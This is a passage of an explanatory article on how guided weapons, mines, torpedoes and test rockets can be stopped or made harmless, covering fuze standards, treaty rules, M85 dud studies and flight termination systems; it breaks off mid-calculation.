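# Switching off a weapon's AI guidance, and why a reliable kill switch is hard to build

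## What is left when a weapon's guidance is switched off

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb, shell, torpedo or drone that corrects its own course towards a target. Its guidance consists of the sensors and computer that decide where it steers. The motor, the explosive and the parts that set off the explosive are separate from the guidance. In some recent weapons, the guidance computer runs software that has learned its behaviour from examples, while older ones follow rules written by an engineer. A kill switch is any way for a person to stop such a weapon after someone has activated it. A person might need one because the target turns out to be a bus, a ceasefire begins or an intruder gets into the software. In 1907, states agreed that a torpedo should become harmless once it has missed, and in November 2026 diplomats at the United Nations were still discussing how people could deactivate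 weapons that pick their own targets.

Switching off the guidance of a weapon already in the air removes its steering but leaves its speed, fuel and explosive. For a weapon in storage, switching off the guidance is a reasonable first step toward stopping it.

### What each part goes on doing

Jackson (2010), in *Overview of Missile Flight Control Systems*, describes a homing missile as a loop. A sensor, usually a radar or infrared seeker, measures the angle of the line from the missile to the target. The guidance computer estimates how fast that line is turning and calculates a steering command, typically a sideways acceleration, to stop the turning. If the line keeps a constant direction while the distance shrinks, the missile and target will collide. A separate flight control system carries out the command. Its autopilot compares the command with the missile's measured motion, and actuators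 move the fins. The missile's movement changes the angle, which the sensor then measures again.

If only the guidance stops, the autopilot and fins still work but receive no new commands. Depending on its design, the missile then holds its last turn or flies straight. If the fins stop responding as well, its path depends on the shape and balance of the airframe. In Jackson's equations, the outcome depends on the sign of the slope of the pitching moment against the angle at which the missile meets the air. After a gust knocks the missile a few degrees off, it swings back if the slope is negative and turns further and further away if the slope is positive. The missile keeps moving in both cases, and in the first it continues as an unguided rocket.

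A missile's motor can run without guidance. *Guidance of Missiles* (Ghose, 2012) divides propulsion into a boost phase of 1 to 15 seconds and a longer sustaining phase, which a solid-fuel motor or a jet engine provides. Once lit, a solid motor normally burns until its propellant runs out, so a missile that loses guidance early may still be gaining speed.

Some weapons also carry a data link, a radio connection. According to IEEE, the engineers' association, ground systems use it to send targeting updates to a missile in flight. If the guidance is switched off, the link can keep receiving messages, but they no longer affect the steering. The reverse case, in which the link is cut but the guidance still works, matters more for a kill switch. A missile with an active seeker carries its own radar transmitter, and Palumbo (2010) calls such a missile self-sufficient once it has locked on. Cutting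 off the launcher's radar or radio at that point does not make the missile miss.

Switching off a weapon's guidance leaves its warhead, fuze and safe-and-arm device in place. The warhead is the explosive charge and its casing. The fuze controls when it goes off, and the safe-and-arm device blocks it until the weapon has met certain conditions. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a summary of three decades of US Navy practice, describes the simplest version, in which a physical barrier separates a sensitive detonator from the main explosive and moves aside only after launch. The launch itself usually moves the barrier. According to a US Navy training text on Integrated Publishing's site, acceleration arms the fuzes of guided missiles, generally after it has lasted a set time. A contact fuze then needs only an impact to close its switch, whether or not the missile was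 steering when it hit.

A proximity fuze, which fires on a near miss, does not depend on the seeker either. Ghose describes a common type with two small radars of its own, mounted behind the guidance section. It fires when it receives a strong enough echo in the right frequency band from within the warhead's lethal radius, and does not respond to echoes from farther away.

The safe-and-arm device mostly protects the people who launch a missile, rather than those endangered if it later loses its way. Fowler explains that the device delays arming until the weapon has left the space around the launcher in which an explosion would hurt the people who fired it. The American fuze safety standard, the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, counts safety failures only up to that moment, or until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024)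 presents the 2017 revision as setting its limits for the same early phases. The standard is very strict about those phases but has nothing comparable to protect a village further along the flight path.

### In the depot and in the air

Many guided bombs are ordinary bombs with a kit attached. The American JDAM is a tail section with satellite and inertial navigation that turns existing free-fall bombs into "smart" ones, according to Air Combat Command's *Joint Direct Attack Munitions GBU 31/32* (2023). (Inertial navigation works out position from the weapon's own measured movements and needs no outside signal.) A technician who takes the kit off in a depot has an ordinary bomb again. A similar kit for artillery gives a rough idea of how much precision is lost. The U.S. Army says that half of its conventional 155 mm shells land within 267 metres of the target at maximum range, compared with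 less than 50 metres with a screw-in guidance fuze. Removing the kit therefore reduces precision and sometimes range, but an army that cares little about precision can still use the bomb. The advantage of doing this in a depot is that the weapon isn't moving, its explosive is still blocked, and somebody can check the work.

Now take a missile in level flight at 300 metres and 250 metres per second, and switch off its guidance and motor together. Ignoring drag and lift, the time it needs to fall from height *h* under gravity *g* is

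t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 300 / 9.81) ≈ 7.8 seconds

and in that time it travels forward

d = v × t = 250 × 7.8 ≈ 1,950 metres.

The weapon comes down almost 2 km further on, at a place nobody chose, and hits at about 260 metres per second, slightly faster than it was flying. This calculation ignores drag, which would shorten the distance. Lift from wings, or a motor that kept running, would lengthen it, possibly by a lot. Each second the operator waits before switching off the guidance moves the point of impact another 250 metres.

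The war in Ukraine offers many examples of weapons with damaged guidance. According to *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, a JDAM bomb that loses its satellite signal should still land within 30 metres of its target using its inertial system alone, so jamming makes the bombs less accurate but does not stop them working. But confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post put the misses in one early period of Russian jamming at between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile (20 metres to 1.2 km). Russia's bolt-on glide kits have a similar weakness. Zanier and Anderson (2025), in *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine*, report that without satellite signals the backup navigation drifts and the bombs veer off course, and that people have found stray bombs on both sides of the front.

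Some Russian glide bombs have fallen on Russia itself. *Dozens of Russian Glide Bombs Have Fallen on Its Own Territory* (The Moscow Times, 2024) lists at least 38 in the Belgorod region between April 2023 and April 2024, based on clean-up and evacuation records that came through Ukrainian intelligence. It also quotes an analyst who calls the guidance kits unreliable. A June 2026 assessment by British military analysts, reported by The Washington Times (2026), cites a count by the Russian outlet Astra of 165 glide bombs on Russian or Russian-held ground in 2024 and 143 in 2025. A glide bomb also hit a house in Belgorod on 16 May 2026 and killed someone. But the British assessment, printed by Kyiv Post (2026), attributes the stray bombs to badly prepared aircraft and tired crews, and does not mention the kits. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how often guidance fails, though the death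 in Belgorod shows that a heavy bomb can still kill when it goes astray, whatever the cause.

### Four places to stop a weapon

A stop can act before launch, by command in flight, through an automatic failsafe, or after the weapon has landed.

Before launch, people have time to act, and the weapon has not yet gone through the events that arm it. Fowler reports that one Navy family of safe-and-arm mechanisms, in service from 1957, has included more than 175,000 devices with no safety failures. He credits the use of launch acceleration as the trigger, because nothing else the weapon goes through produces a similar acceleration.

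While the weapon is in flight, a person can send an abort command, which orders it to break off the attack. The command needs a working link, a receiver that accepts it, and enough remaining flight for the weapon to respond usefully. In the example above, an abort command that arrives two seconds before impact leaves 500 metres of travel.

A failsafe is what a system does by itself when a part fails or contact is lost, so it needs no link. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite, has a failsafe described in *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. If jamming keeps the shell from ever picking up the satellite signal, it follows an ordinary unguided path and does not explode on landing. The gun crew aims in advance so that this path ends at a point marked "safe to discard". DOT&E recorded that in a test in late 2004, two of three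 shells landed within seven metres of the target, and the third never found the signal and flew to its planned discard area. Later tests checked that shells which fail to guide do not explode. Choosing the discard point proved harder, and in a built-up area there may be no good one. A later DOT&E letter, *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectile*, called the management of these impact points "less than satisfactory" and asked the Army for better software and training.

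Weapons that don't go off end up on the ground, where disposal specialists deal with them. The American standard requires fuzes to have features that help those specialists make them safe, and requires electrically fired ones to drain their firing energy within 30 minutes of failing or reaching the end of their armed life. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* says that an older, mechanical fuze stays armed for good once armed, even if it was a dud, while an electronic one becomes safe when it loses power. The company is promoting electronic fuzes there, so its claim about them deserves some caution, and even a safe fuze leaves the explosive lying in the field.

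### Failed stops and false stops

A kill switch can fail to work when someone needs it (a failed stop) or activate when nobody authorized to use it wanted it to (a false stop). Making one of these failures less common tends to make the other more common.

The Army's screw-in fuze has only one number to adjust, the maximum miss distance. About five seconds before landing, the fuze predicts how far the shell will miss, and if that exceeds 150 metres the shell lands without exploding. If shells scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, with half landing inside 50 metres, and the prediction is perfect, the share falling outside a radius of R metres is 2 to the power −(R/50)². At 150 metres that is about 0.2 per cent, so the failsafe wastes almost no shells, but a shell heading for a house 140 metres from the target still explodes. Tightening the limit to 100 metres turns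 about 6 per cent of shells into duds. At 50 metres half become duds, including many that the gunners would have wanted to explode.

Adding equipment has the same problem. Redington gives the arithmetic that fuze engineers use. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, and the probability that at least one happens is their sum minus that product. In an invented example, a radio receiver misses a genuine abort command once in 100 flights and reacts to a spurious one once in 1,000.

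| Arrangement | Failed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, and either can stop the weapon | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Two, and both must agree | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, and any two must agree | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 330,000 |

Three receivers with a vote produce fewer failed stops and fewer false stops than a single one, so extra money and weight can remove part of the trade-off. The designer still has to decide how many receivers must agree. Letting any one of them stop the weapon would cut failed stops to 1 in 1,000,000 but raise false stops to about 1 in 330. All these figures assume that the receivers fail independently, yet a jammer that blocks one may well block all three. Fowler warns about this assumption, giving the example of a fuze whose two supposedly separate safety signals are both plain voltages,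 so that one stray current satisfies both.

Fuze designers have long accepted many false stops to avoid one failed stop. The requirements Fowler cites allow a safe-and-arm device one safety failure in a million, but even the strictest reliability requirement, 0.995, allows five in every thousand to fail to work. A military will probably want a different balance for a switch that acts in flight, because an enemy can try to cause false stops. Jamming might do this to Excalibur, whose failsafe turns a shell into a dud if it never receives a satellite signal. Russia jams those signals, and according to Ukrainian assessments reported in The Washington Post, Excalibur's hit rate fell from over 50 per cent to under 10 per cent within months. The assessments attribute the fall to jamming, but the later figures rest on few observed shots, and the published account does not separate shells that failed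 safe from shells that missed.

### A safe state

Both errors would matter less if stopping were always harmless. Stopping a factory robot almost always is, because the arm stands still when it loses power and someone can walk over and inspect it. Engineers call a condition in which a stopped system harms no one its safe state, and where they can, they design the machine to enter that state when it loses power. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, which showed "stop" if a wire broke.

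Not every vehicle can reach such a state. *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, a paper on computer-controlled transport, notes that shutting down works well for trains and lifts, and most of the time for cars, though not for a car accelerating onto a motorway with no hard shoulder. An aircraft has to keep functioning until it can land. A missile is even harder to make safe, because it cannot land and carries a charge built to explode when it arrives.

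Whether a missile has a safe state depends on where it is and whether its warhead is armed. A missile over open water may be able to reach a safe state within seconds, while one over a city may have none within range. Operators who plan for this choose a crash point beforehand, often at sea, but an aborted missile can reach it only if its guidance still works.

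## From 1907: torpedoes, mines and submunitions that had to disarm themselves

States wrote rules for making stray weapons harmless at sea long before anyone could send a weapon an abort command. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, floating charges that explode when a ship touches them, and many drifted into shipping lanes. The Paris chamber of commerce complained, and the U.S. State Department (1906) replied that it would favour an international agreement on mines liable to drift. *The Peace Conference*, a telegram printed in the New Zealand newspaper Press (1907), reports China's statement that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors during that war.

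The conference at The Hague responded with Hague Convention VIII. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, Article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they have missed their target.

No command could have met these requirements, because a mine of 1907 had no receiver. A crew that wanted to stop one had to find it and go up to it, so the only practical place for a shutoff was inside the mine. A clock also works without information about what is approaching, which suits a device that reacts to a fishing boat exactly as it does to a battleship. And a time limit keeps the danger within a known area. In a current of one knot, a loose mine drifts about 1.85 km in an hour, but 44 km in a day.

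But a mine with a clock goes dead on schedule even if the enemy fleet arrives ten minutes later. Navies would not accept this for anchored mines. According to *The Peace Convention*, a telegram in another New Zealand paper, the Colonist (1907), the Dutch proposed allowing anchored mines in the area of active operations if they became harmless within two hours. Britain accepted the idea, but Germany opposed it with support from Austria and Russia. Article 1 as adopted sets no time limit for an anchored mine that stays on its mooring.

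Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, counts 28 ratifications of the convention and notes that, under Article 7, its rules bind the parties only in a war where every belligerent has joined. Russia never joined. Plotnikov still thinks the rules reflect principles that bind all states, such as the duty to distinguish civilian ships from military ones. The problem persists in the Black Sea, where anchored mines of uncertain origin have been breaking loose since 2022. Plotnikov also suggests that sea drones that lie in wait and use AI to pick out warships may sometimes count as mines, in which case the state that placed them would have to remove them when the war ends.

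### The torpedo that came back

The Hague rule on torpedoes covers only what happens after a miss, so it does not apply to a torpedo that is still running and has turned the wrong way.

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang was attacking a convoy in the Formosa Strait. The U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a damage report based on survivors' accounts, describes how the crew spent about an hour checking their last two torpedoes, including the gyroscopes and steering gear. The first ran straight, but the second curved sharply to the left as soon as it came out of the tube. The crew went to emergency speed and tried to swing the submarine clear, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. The roll in the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)* lists 87 men, nine of whom survived.

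The torpedo had the kind of safety device that the fuze standards require. A small propeller, turned by the water flowing past, armed the exploder after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. But the propeller measured how far the torpedo had travelled through the water, whether straight or in a circle. Tang's torpedo had therefore armed about eight seconds before it hit, while still close to the submarine. The U.S. Navy found evidence that another submarine, USS Tullibee, had been lost in the same way seven months earlier, and noted that a device against circular runs was in development.

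A later specification, *MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, explains how one such device works in the Mark 37 torpedo. A spinning gyroscope keeps its axis pointing in a fixed direction while the torpedo turns around it. If the torpedo turns between 165 and 175 degrees from its firing course, in either direction, electrical contacts close and shut it off. The geometry makes this a sensible place for the limit. A torpedo that has turned through an angle θ on a circle of radius r is at a distance from its starting point of

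d = 2r × sin(θ/2)

At 170 degrees the distance is 1.99r, close to the maximum of 2r, so the device acts just before the torpedo starts to come back. If Tang's torpedo turned steadily through nearly a full circle in its 20 seconds, a limit of 170 degrees would have stopped it after nine or ten seconds, before it had armed. Shutting off the motor also works better under water than in the air, because drag stops a torpedo quickly.

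But the Mark 37 must be free to turn when it attacks, and a target may well lead it back the way it came. The specification therefore has the contacts withdraw when the torpedo enters its attack phase. This avoids false stops but removes the safeguard during the part of the run in which the torpedo steers most freely.

Engineers had already met this difficulty with the first homing torpedoes, which steered themselves towards a target. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes how they limited where the homing could work. Some torpedoes ran straight until they were near the target. In air-launched ones, a "ceiling switch" disabled the homing above a preset depth, for example 40 feet, to protect friendly ships on the surface. In torpedoes that submarines fired at escort ships, a "floor switch" disabled the homing below a preset depth, so that the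 torpedo would not home on the submerged submarine that had fired it. These switches turned off the guidance automatically, without a signal from anyone, but they protected only vessels that stayed above the ceiling or below the floor.

### Two mechanisms for one mine

On land, a mine stays where it fell, and the danger can last for decades after a war. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a UN agreement on mines and booby-traps, deals with this by requiring two separate mechanisms. Self-destruction means that an automatic device destroys the mine. Self-deactivation means that the mine becomes inoperable because a part it needs, such as a battery, has run out for good. (The protocol has a third term, self-neutralization, for a mechanism that makes a mine inoperable without destroying it and without depending on such a part running out.)

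The protocol's figures apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets, and to those laid by hand outside fenced and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the two mechanisms combined, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 of these mines. By day 30, at least 900 must have blown themselves up, which leaves up to 100. By day 120, at most one may still work, so self-deactivation has to catch 99 of the 100:

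0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The better the self-destruct mechanism, the less reliable the backup has to be. If only 10 mines in 1,000 fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation needs to disable nine of those ten. An army that just meets the standard can leave up to 100 of every 1,000 mines working in the ground for most of the three months between the two deadlines. After that, up to 99 deactivated mines remain, still containing their explosive, and they count as successes under the protocol.

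One flat battery could disable both the self-destruct circuit and the mine, so, as with duplicate radio receivers, the two mechanisms may not fail independently. The pairing is still better than this may suggest, because the mine would no longer work, which is the purpose of the backup. It would be worse if a fault stopped the self-destruct mechanism but left the mine able to explode for longer than its designers intended.

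The protocol is much looser about anti-vehicle mines. Scattered ones need an effective self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a self-deactivating backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no percentages for them. How long these mines may stay active was still among the most disputed issues in 2006, according to a United Nations paper from talks on the subject. States could also delay applying the anti-personnel standard to older stocks for up to nine years. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* lists 107 parties. They must report each year, and their reports can cover how they meet the technical requirements, but the text prescribes no test that a mine must pass.

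### What searchers found in Lebanon

The best field evidence on self-destruct devices comes from the M85, a submunition (or bomblet), which is one of many small explosive charges that a shell releases above its target. Israel Military Industries designed it to fix the poor reliability of older American bomblets, and in 2007 governments widely regarded it as the best of its type. A British bomb disposal specialist, a Norwegian defence scientist and an adviser at the charity Norwegian People's Aid studied its performance in detail in King, Dullum and Østern (2007), *M85*.

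An M85 bomblet arms itself after it leaves the spinning shell, and arming lights a slow-burning chemical delay. The bomblet should explode on landing. If it doesn't, the delay should make it self-destruct 15 seconds after the delay was lit, normally five to seven seconds after the bomblet lands. But the self-destruct device cannot work if arming stops partway, and King and colleagues count at least 20 ways arming can do so. The device also shares a detonator with the impact fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both.

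The Norwegian army had tested 9,408 of these bomblets on hard gravel in 2006 and found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11 per cent. The self-destruct device had little effect on that rate, because almost all the bomblets exploded on impact. Only 35 armed bomblets failed to do so, and the device set off 26 of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent. The test therefore mainly measured how well the impact fuzes worked on gravel, and gave very little evidence about the device that was supposed to make the weapon acceptable.

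For Lebanon, where Israel had used M85s in the 2006 war, the researchers had no firing records. They worked backwards from what was on the ground. Each shell carried 49 bomblets, so by finding empty shell casings and the base parts that fall off in flight, they could work out how many bomblets had landed at a site. Clearance teams then searched the surface and the soil below for duds, and the researchers added those that others had already removed from known positions. Three sites gave firm figures:

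| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

At the Norwegian test rate, 392 bomblets would have left about four duds, but the searchers found 42. Their count left out bomblets from shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. With those included, the failure rate at CBU 601 Alpha rises to 25 per cent.

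Eight shells are a small sample, and the researchers only knew about places where someone had reported unexploded bomblets, so a site where every M85 worked would not have entered the study. These results can't give an average for the whole war, and King and colleagues don't claim that they do. But it is hard to see how selection alone could make a 1 per cent failure rate look like 10 per cent at three separate sites. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the research while Norway was leading talks on a ban, which is a reason to look closely at the method. King and colleagues do at least give the counts of casings and duds for each site.

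In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had failed. In the Norwegian tests, about one dud in ten was fully armed. The causes given in the study include damage as the bomblets left the shell, faulty detonators and the faster spin that comes with larger propellant charges. Conditions in Lebanon were fairly favourable for the weapon, because the ground was mostly hard and the gun crews were under little pressure.

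### How makers and armies defended it

Armies and manufacturers had defended the M85 with test results, mostly before the Lebanon figures came out. Britain's Ministry of Defence told the campaign group Landmine Action that its commanders in Iraq in 2003 had assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent. British guns fired 102,802 M85s there, so that rate implied about 760 duds. A Norwegian disposal expert who worked in the area remembered two to four duds per shell, which would make the total between 4,000 and 8,000. His recollection is weaker evidence than the Lebanese searches, but it also suggests that the M85 failed more often than the tests had indicated. When a 2005 trial in Norway gave a failure rate of 2.3 per cent, the ministry combined it with the older result and reported 1.9 per cent.

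Switzerland held a modified version and argued that the Lebanese experience did not apply to it. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most of the causes of failure. Others objected that nobody could calculate a failure rate without the Israeli army's firing records, which it had not released. That objection is fair for any countrywide figure, but much weaker for a single site with 17 duds and debris from three shells.

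Israel Military Industries used a different measure, the "hazardous dud rate", which counts only fully armed duds. In a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry in February 2007, it put the M85's rate at 0.06 per cent. By that measure, the rate at the Lebanese sites was around 5 per cent, about 80 times the company's figure. The measure also rests on the assumption that unarmed duds are safe to leave lying around.

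Norway's defence research institute tested this assumption and expected to confirm it. Its staff put unarmed duds into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Of 93 unarmed M85 bomblets, 18 exploded. The shaking had evidently restarted the arming process where it had stopped. A dud that is unarmed when inspected can therefore become armed later if it is jolted in transport.

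### Five conditions in the 2008 convention

The results came out as governments were deciding what a cluster munitions treaty should ban. Britain had proposed banning only bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism, which would have allowed the M85. In separate UN talks, Germany had suggested a limit of 1 per cent on "dangerous" duds.

Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, neither a self-destruct device nor a failure rate, however low, is enough to exempt a weapon from the ban. The *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, reprints the treaty as an annex. Apart from weapons built only for air defence, a munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each is exempt only if it meets all five conditions below, and the M85 artillery shell meets none of them.

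| Condition for the exception | M85 shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 292 g |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | No target sensor |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Burning chemical delay |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

The limit on the number of submunitions probably protects civilians more than either electronic device. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, an M85 shell leaves about five duds, while a shell with nine submunitions leaves fewer than one on average. King and colleagues calculate that even at a failure rate of 1 per cent, one full load from an American-designed rocket launcher, 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each, would leave 77 duds.

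An inspector can also check most of these conditions by examining the weapon. A failure rate is far harder to check, as even a trial of 10,000 bomblets may be too small to prove a rate below 1 per cent. According to the study, such trials are also prohibitively expensive for advanced submunitions with their own target sensors, which are the weapons the exception allows. Their self-destruct devices may well be better than the M85's, since burning delays like the one it uses are known to suffer from age and rough conditions, but the convention doesn't require anyone to show how much better they are.

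### A dead mine in a field

Self-destruction and self-deactivation leave different things behind, which still matters because both mechanisms now appear in the 2025–2026 treaty text on autonomous weapons. When self-destruction works, it removes the explosive, but the blast can hurt anyone nearby, and with a mine that could be weeks after the soldiers have left. When it fails, it can make disposal harder. An M85 dud can go off in two ways instead of one, and specialists cannot make an armed one safe by hand, although they sometimes can with older types.

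Self-deactivation avoids the unattended explosion but leaves the whole mine in place, and someone who finds it cannot see that the battery is flat. If 100 mines remain from the original 1,000, perhaps 99 are dead, but the live one looks the same. The finder's only sensible choice is to leave the mine alone and report it, and a clearance team has to treat all 100 as live. *Amended Protocol II* bans anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when someone tampers with it, if they can still work after a self-deactivating mine has shut down.

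Farmers suffer much of the harm, whatever state the weapons are in. The owners of the land at CBU 804 and CBU 805 had not been able to use it since the war. In the village of Aynata, clearance workers had removed at least 17 M85 duds from the surface of gardens and olive groves. On 5 April 2007, a woman working in her garden there disturbed another under the soil, and it killed her.

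## From 1946: destroying missiles in flight by radio command

Radio let people send commands to a weapon after launch. In 1946, the US Army began firing captured German V-2 rockets in New Mexico, with a receiver on board that let a safety officer cut off the fuel. Ten years later, operators lost control of a drone and a cruise missile.

The drone was a Hellcat, an old fighter that the US Navy had converted into a flying target. On 16 August 1956 it took off from Point Mugu, on the Californian coast, stopped responding to its controllers and turned towards Los Angeles. Experts suspect that either the transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft had failed. The Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'* describes how the Navy called in two jet interceptors, which fired all 208 of their rockets without hitting the drone. According to the X-Hunters, two researchers who found the wreck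 in 1997, a design fault stopped the jets' automatic firing system from working in a turn, and the pilots had no gun sights to fall back on because the sights had been removed a month earlier. The rockets started brush fires that kept 500 firefighters busy for two days, and a fragment flew through the front window of a house while a woman and her six-year-old son were inside. The Hellcat ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, where it cut some power lines but did no other damage.

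The Snark was a jet-powered cruise missile weighing about 22 tonnes. On 5 December 1956, one left Cape Canaveral in Florida to fly to Puerto Rico and back. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004), it drifted eight miles to the right for every hundred it flew and did not respond to steering commands. Near the Bahamas, the safety officer sent the destruct signal, but it had no effect. Stations further along the island chain also tried and failed. At the last station, on St Lucia, four technicians reportedly circled the console, each trying the signal in turn. Fighters from Puerto Rico took off too late, and radar last showed the missile off Venezuela, heading for Brazil. Nobody seems to know exactly where it came down. Hunters reportedly found it in a part of Brazil 2,800 miles from the Cape, but it probably had fuel for only about 2,450.

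The US Air Force traced the failure to the missile's power supply. The destruct equipment had an emergency battery, but switching to it required a minimum voltage on the main supply. The voltage had already dropped below that, so the battery could not take over. More stations and more people at the console could not help, because every signal went to the same unpowered equipment. Later Snarks had a second power line.

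### How a flight termination system works

A flight termination system is separate equipment on a test missile or rocket that ends its flight on command or automatically. American test ranges share a design standard for it, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), also called RCC 319.

The process starts with tracking. Radar, satellite navigation or the vehicle's own inertial sensors show where it is and how fast it is going. A safety officer compares this track with limits that analysts set before the flight, and ends the flight if the vehicle crosses one. The limits have to lie well short of any town, because the vehicle keeps moving while the data reach the screen, the officer reacts, the signal goes out and the equipment on board responds. Most ranges accept up to a quarter of a second for the equipment on board. Suppose the other delays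 add up to three seconds and a missile is heading for a town at 1,000 metres per second. Before anything happens to it, it covers

d = v × t = 1,000 × 3.25 = 3,250 metres

and the debris then travels further.

The safety officer works for the range, and the missile's owner may not activate the system without the range's approval. This matters because an owner may be tempted to give an expensive vehicle a few more seconds to recover.

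The officer's signal must arrive with about 16 times the power the receiver needs (a margin of 12 decibels) in 95 per cent of directions around the vehicle, since a tumbling missile can point its antennas anywhere. The vehicle normally carries two receivers, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. The standard calls for placing them as far apart as possible, for example on opposite sides of the body. The batteries must be independent of the vehicle's other electrical systems, which rules out the Snark's arrangement. A receiver accepts the command to terminate only after receiving a command to arm, so one stray or garbled message is not enough to destroy the vehicle.

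The method of termination depends on the vehicle. In a solid-fuel missile, an explosive charge breaks open the motor, which then loses pressure and thrust. With liquid fuel, the officer can shut down the engines first, and the charge then ruptures the tanks and scatters the propellant. The charge must not detonate the propellant. For an unmanned aircraft, moving the control surfaces so that it can no longer glide may be better than using explosives. Because all these methods take away thrust and lift, whatever remains falls much closer to the point where the officer acted than it would if only the guidance were switched off. Nobody can reverse them once they have begun.

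A vehicle that can no longer receive commands needs a failsafe. The ground station sends a continuous signal, and the receiver ends the flight if that signal is missing for longer than a set time. A second timer ends the flight if electrical power drops for too long, because low voltage can prevent a stop, as it did on the Snark. This timer must act while the voltage is still high enough for the equipment to work, and well before the drop can disable it. For example, if a component can survive a drop of one millisecond, the timer must act after half a millisecond.

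A failsafe of this kind makes false stops more likely. To reduce that risk, designers can connect the two receivers so that either one, while it still has its signal and power, blocks the other's automatic response. The flight then ends automatically only if both receivers lose signal or power, but a direct command from the officer still needs only one working receiver.

The standard is much stricter about failed stops than about false ones. A failed stop endangers the public, so the system must have a reliability of at least 0.999. In a false stop, the owner usually loses a missile, and may formally accept that risk as long as it does not endanger people. The standard also requires crewed aircraft converted into targets, like the Hellcat, to have at least one termination link separate from the link for flying them. If a remotely piloted aircraft has no autopilot, losing the control link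 must leave it unable to glide, so that it comes down inside an area cleared of people.

Some rockets now carry a computer that compares their position with stored limits and ends the flight without an officer or a radio link. It needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, with no gap in the data longer than three seconds. Such a system may replace the radio command only with approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Independent reviewers must check its software, which must not contain undocumented features. They can test the computer against its limits because people set those limits before the flight.

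### The launch rules in force in December 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates commercial launches in the United States. Its older rules, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required an analysis showing a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. A single set of rules, Part 450, has replaced them. It took effect in March 2021, but the Congressional Research Service notes that companies could keep using older licences until 10 March 2026. A week after that date, the FAA (2026) announced that all licensing would be under Part 450.

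Part 450 does not require a destruct system on every rocket. The requirement depends on conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a particular failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. If this figure is above 0.01 (one casualty per hundred such failures) in areas the operator does not control, an operator that relies on aborting the flight needs a "highly reliable" system, which again means 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Between 0.001 and 0.01, FAA guidance describes a "reduced reliability" system. This system falls under a more general rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, that no credible fault may increase the risk to the public. An operator can also avoid the need for an abort system by showing that the casualty figure is low enough or that the rocket is reliable enough.

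On 9 November 2026, the FAA proposed letting operators switch off the abort capability for one phase of a flight and switch it back on for a later one. At present, they can stop using it only for the rest of the flight. The change would add a step that can fail, since the system would have to come back on. The proposal is not in force, and comments are due by 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports that a broader overhaul of licensing will follow in 2027.

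### Proving a reliability of 0.999

A reliability of 0.999 means that the system works at least 999 times in 1,000. The 95 per cent says how sure engineers must be of that. If a system works with probability R, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is R to the power n. Trials alone are convincing enough once a system that only just reached 0.999 would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

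0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if one fails. No programme can afford to destroy that many missiles, and even 100 perfect trials would demonstrate a reliability of only 0.97 at the same confidence.

A second channel looks like a way out, because 0.97 takes just 99 perfect trials. If two channels each work 97 times in 100 and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

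1 − 0.03² = 0.9991

which meets the requirement. But suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, a bad batch of parts or a mistake in the software. The chance that the whole system fails is then

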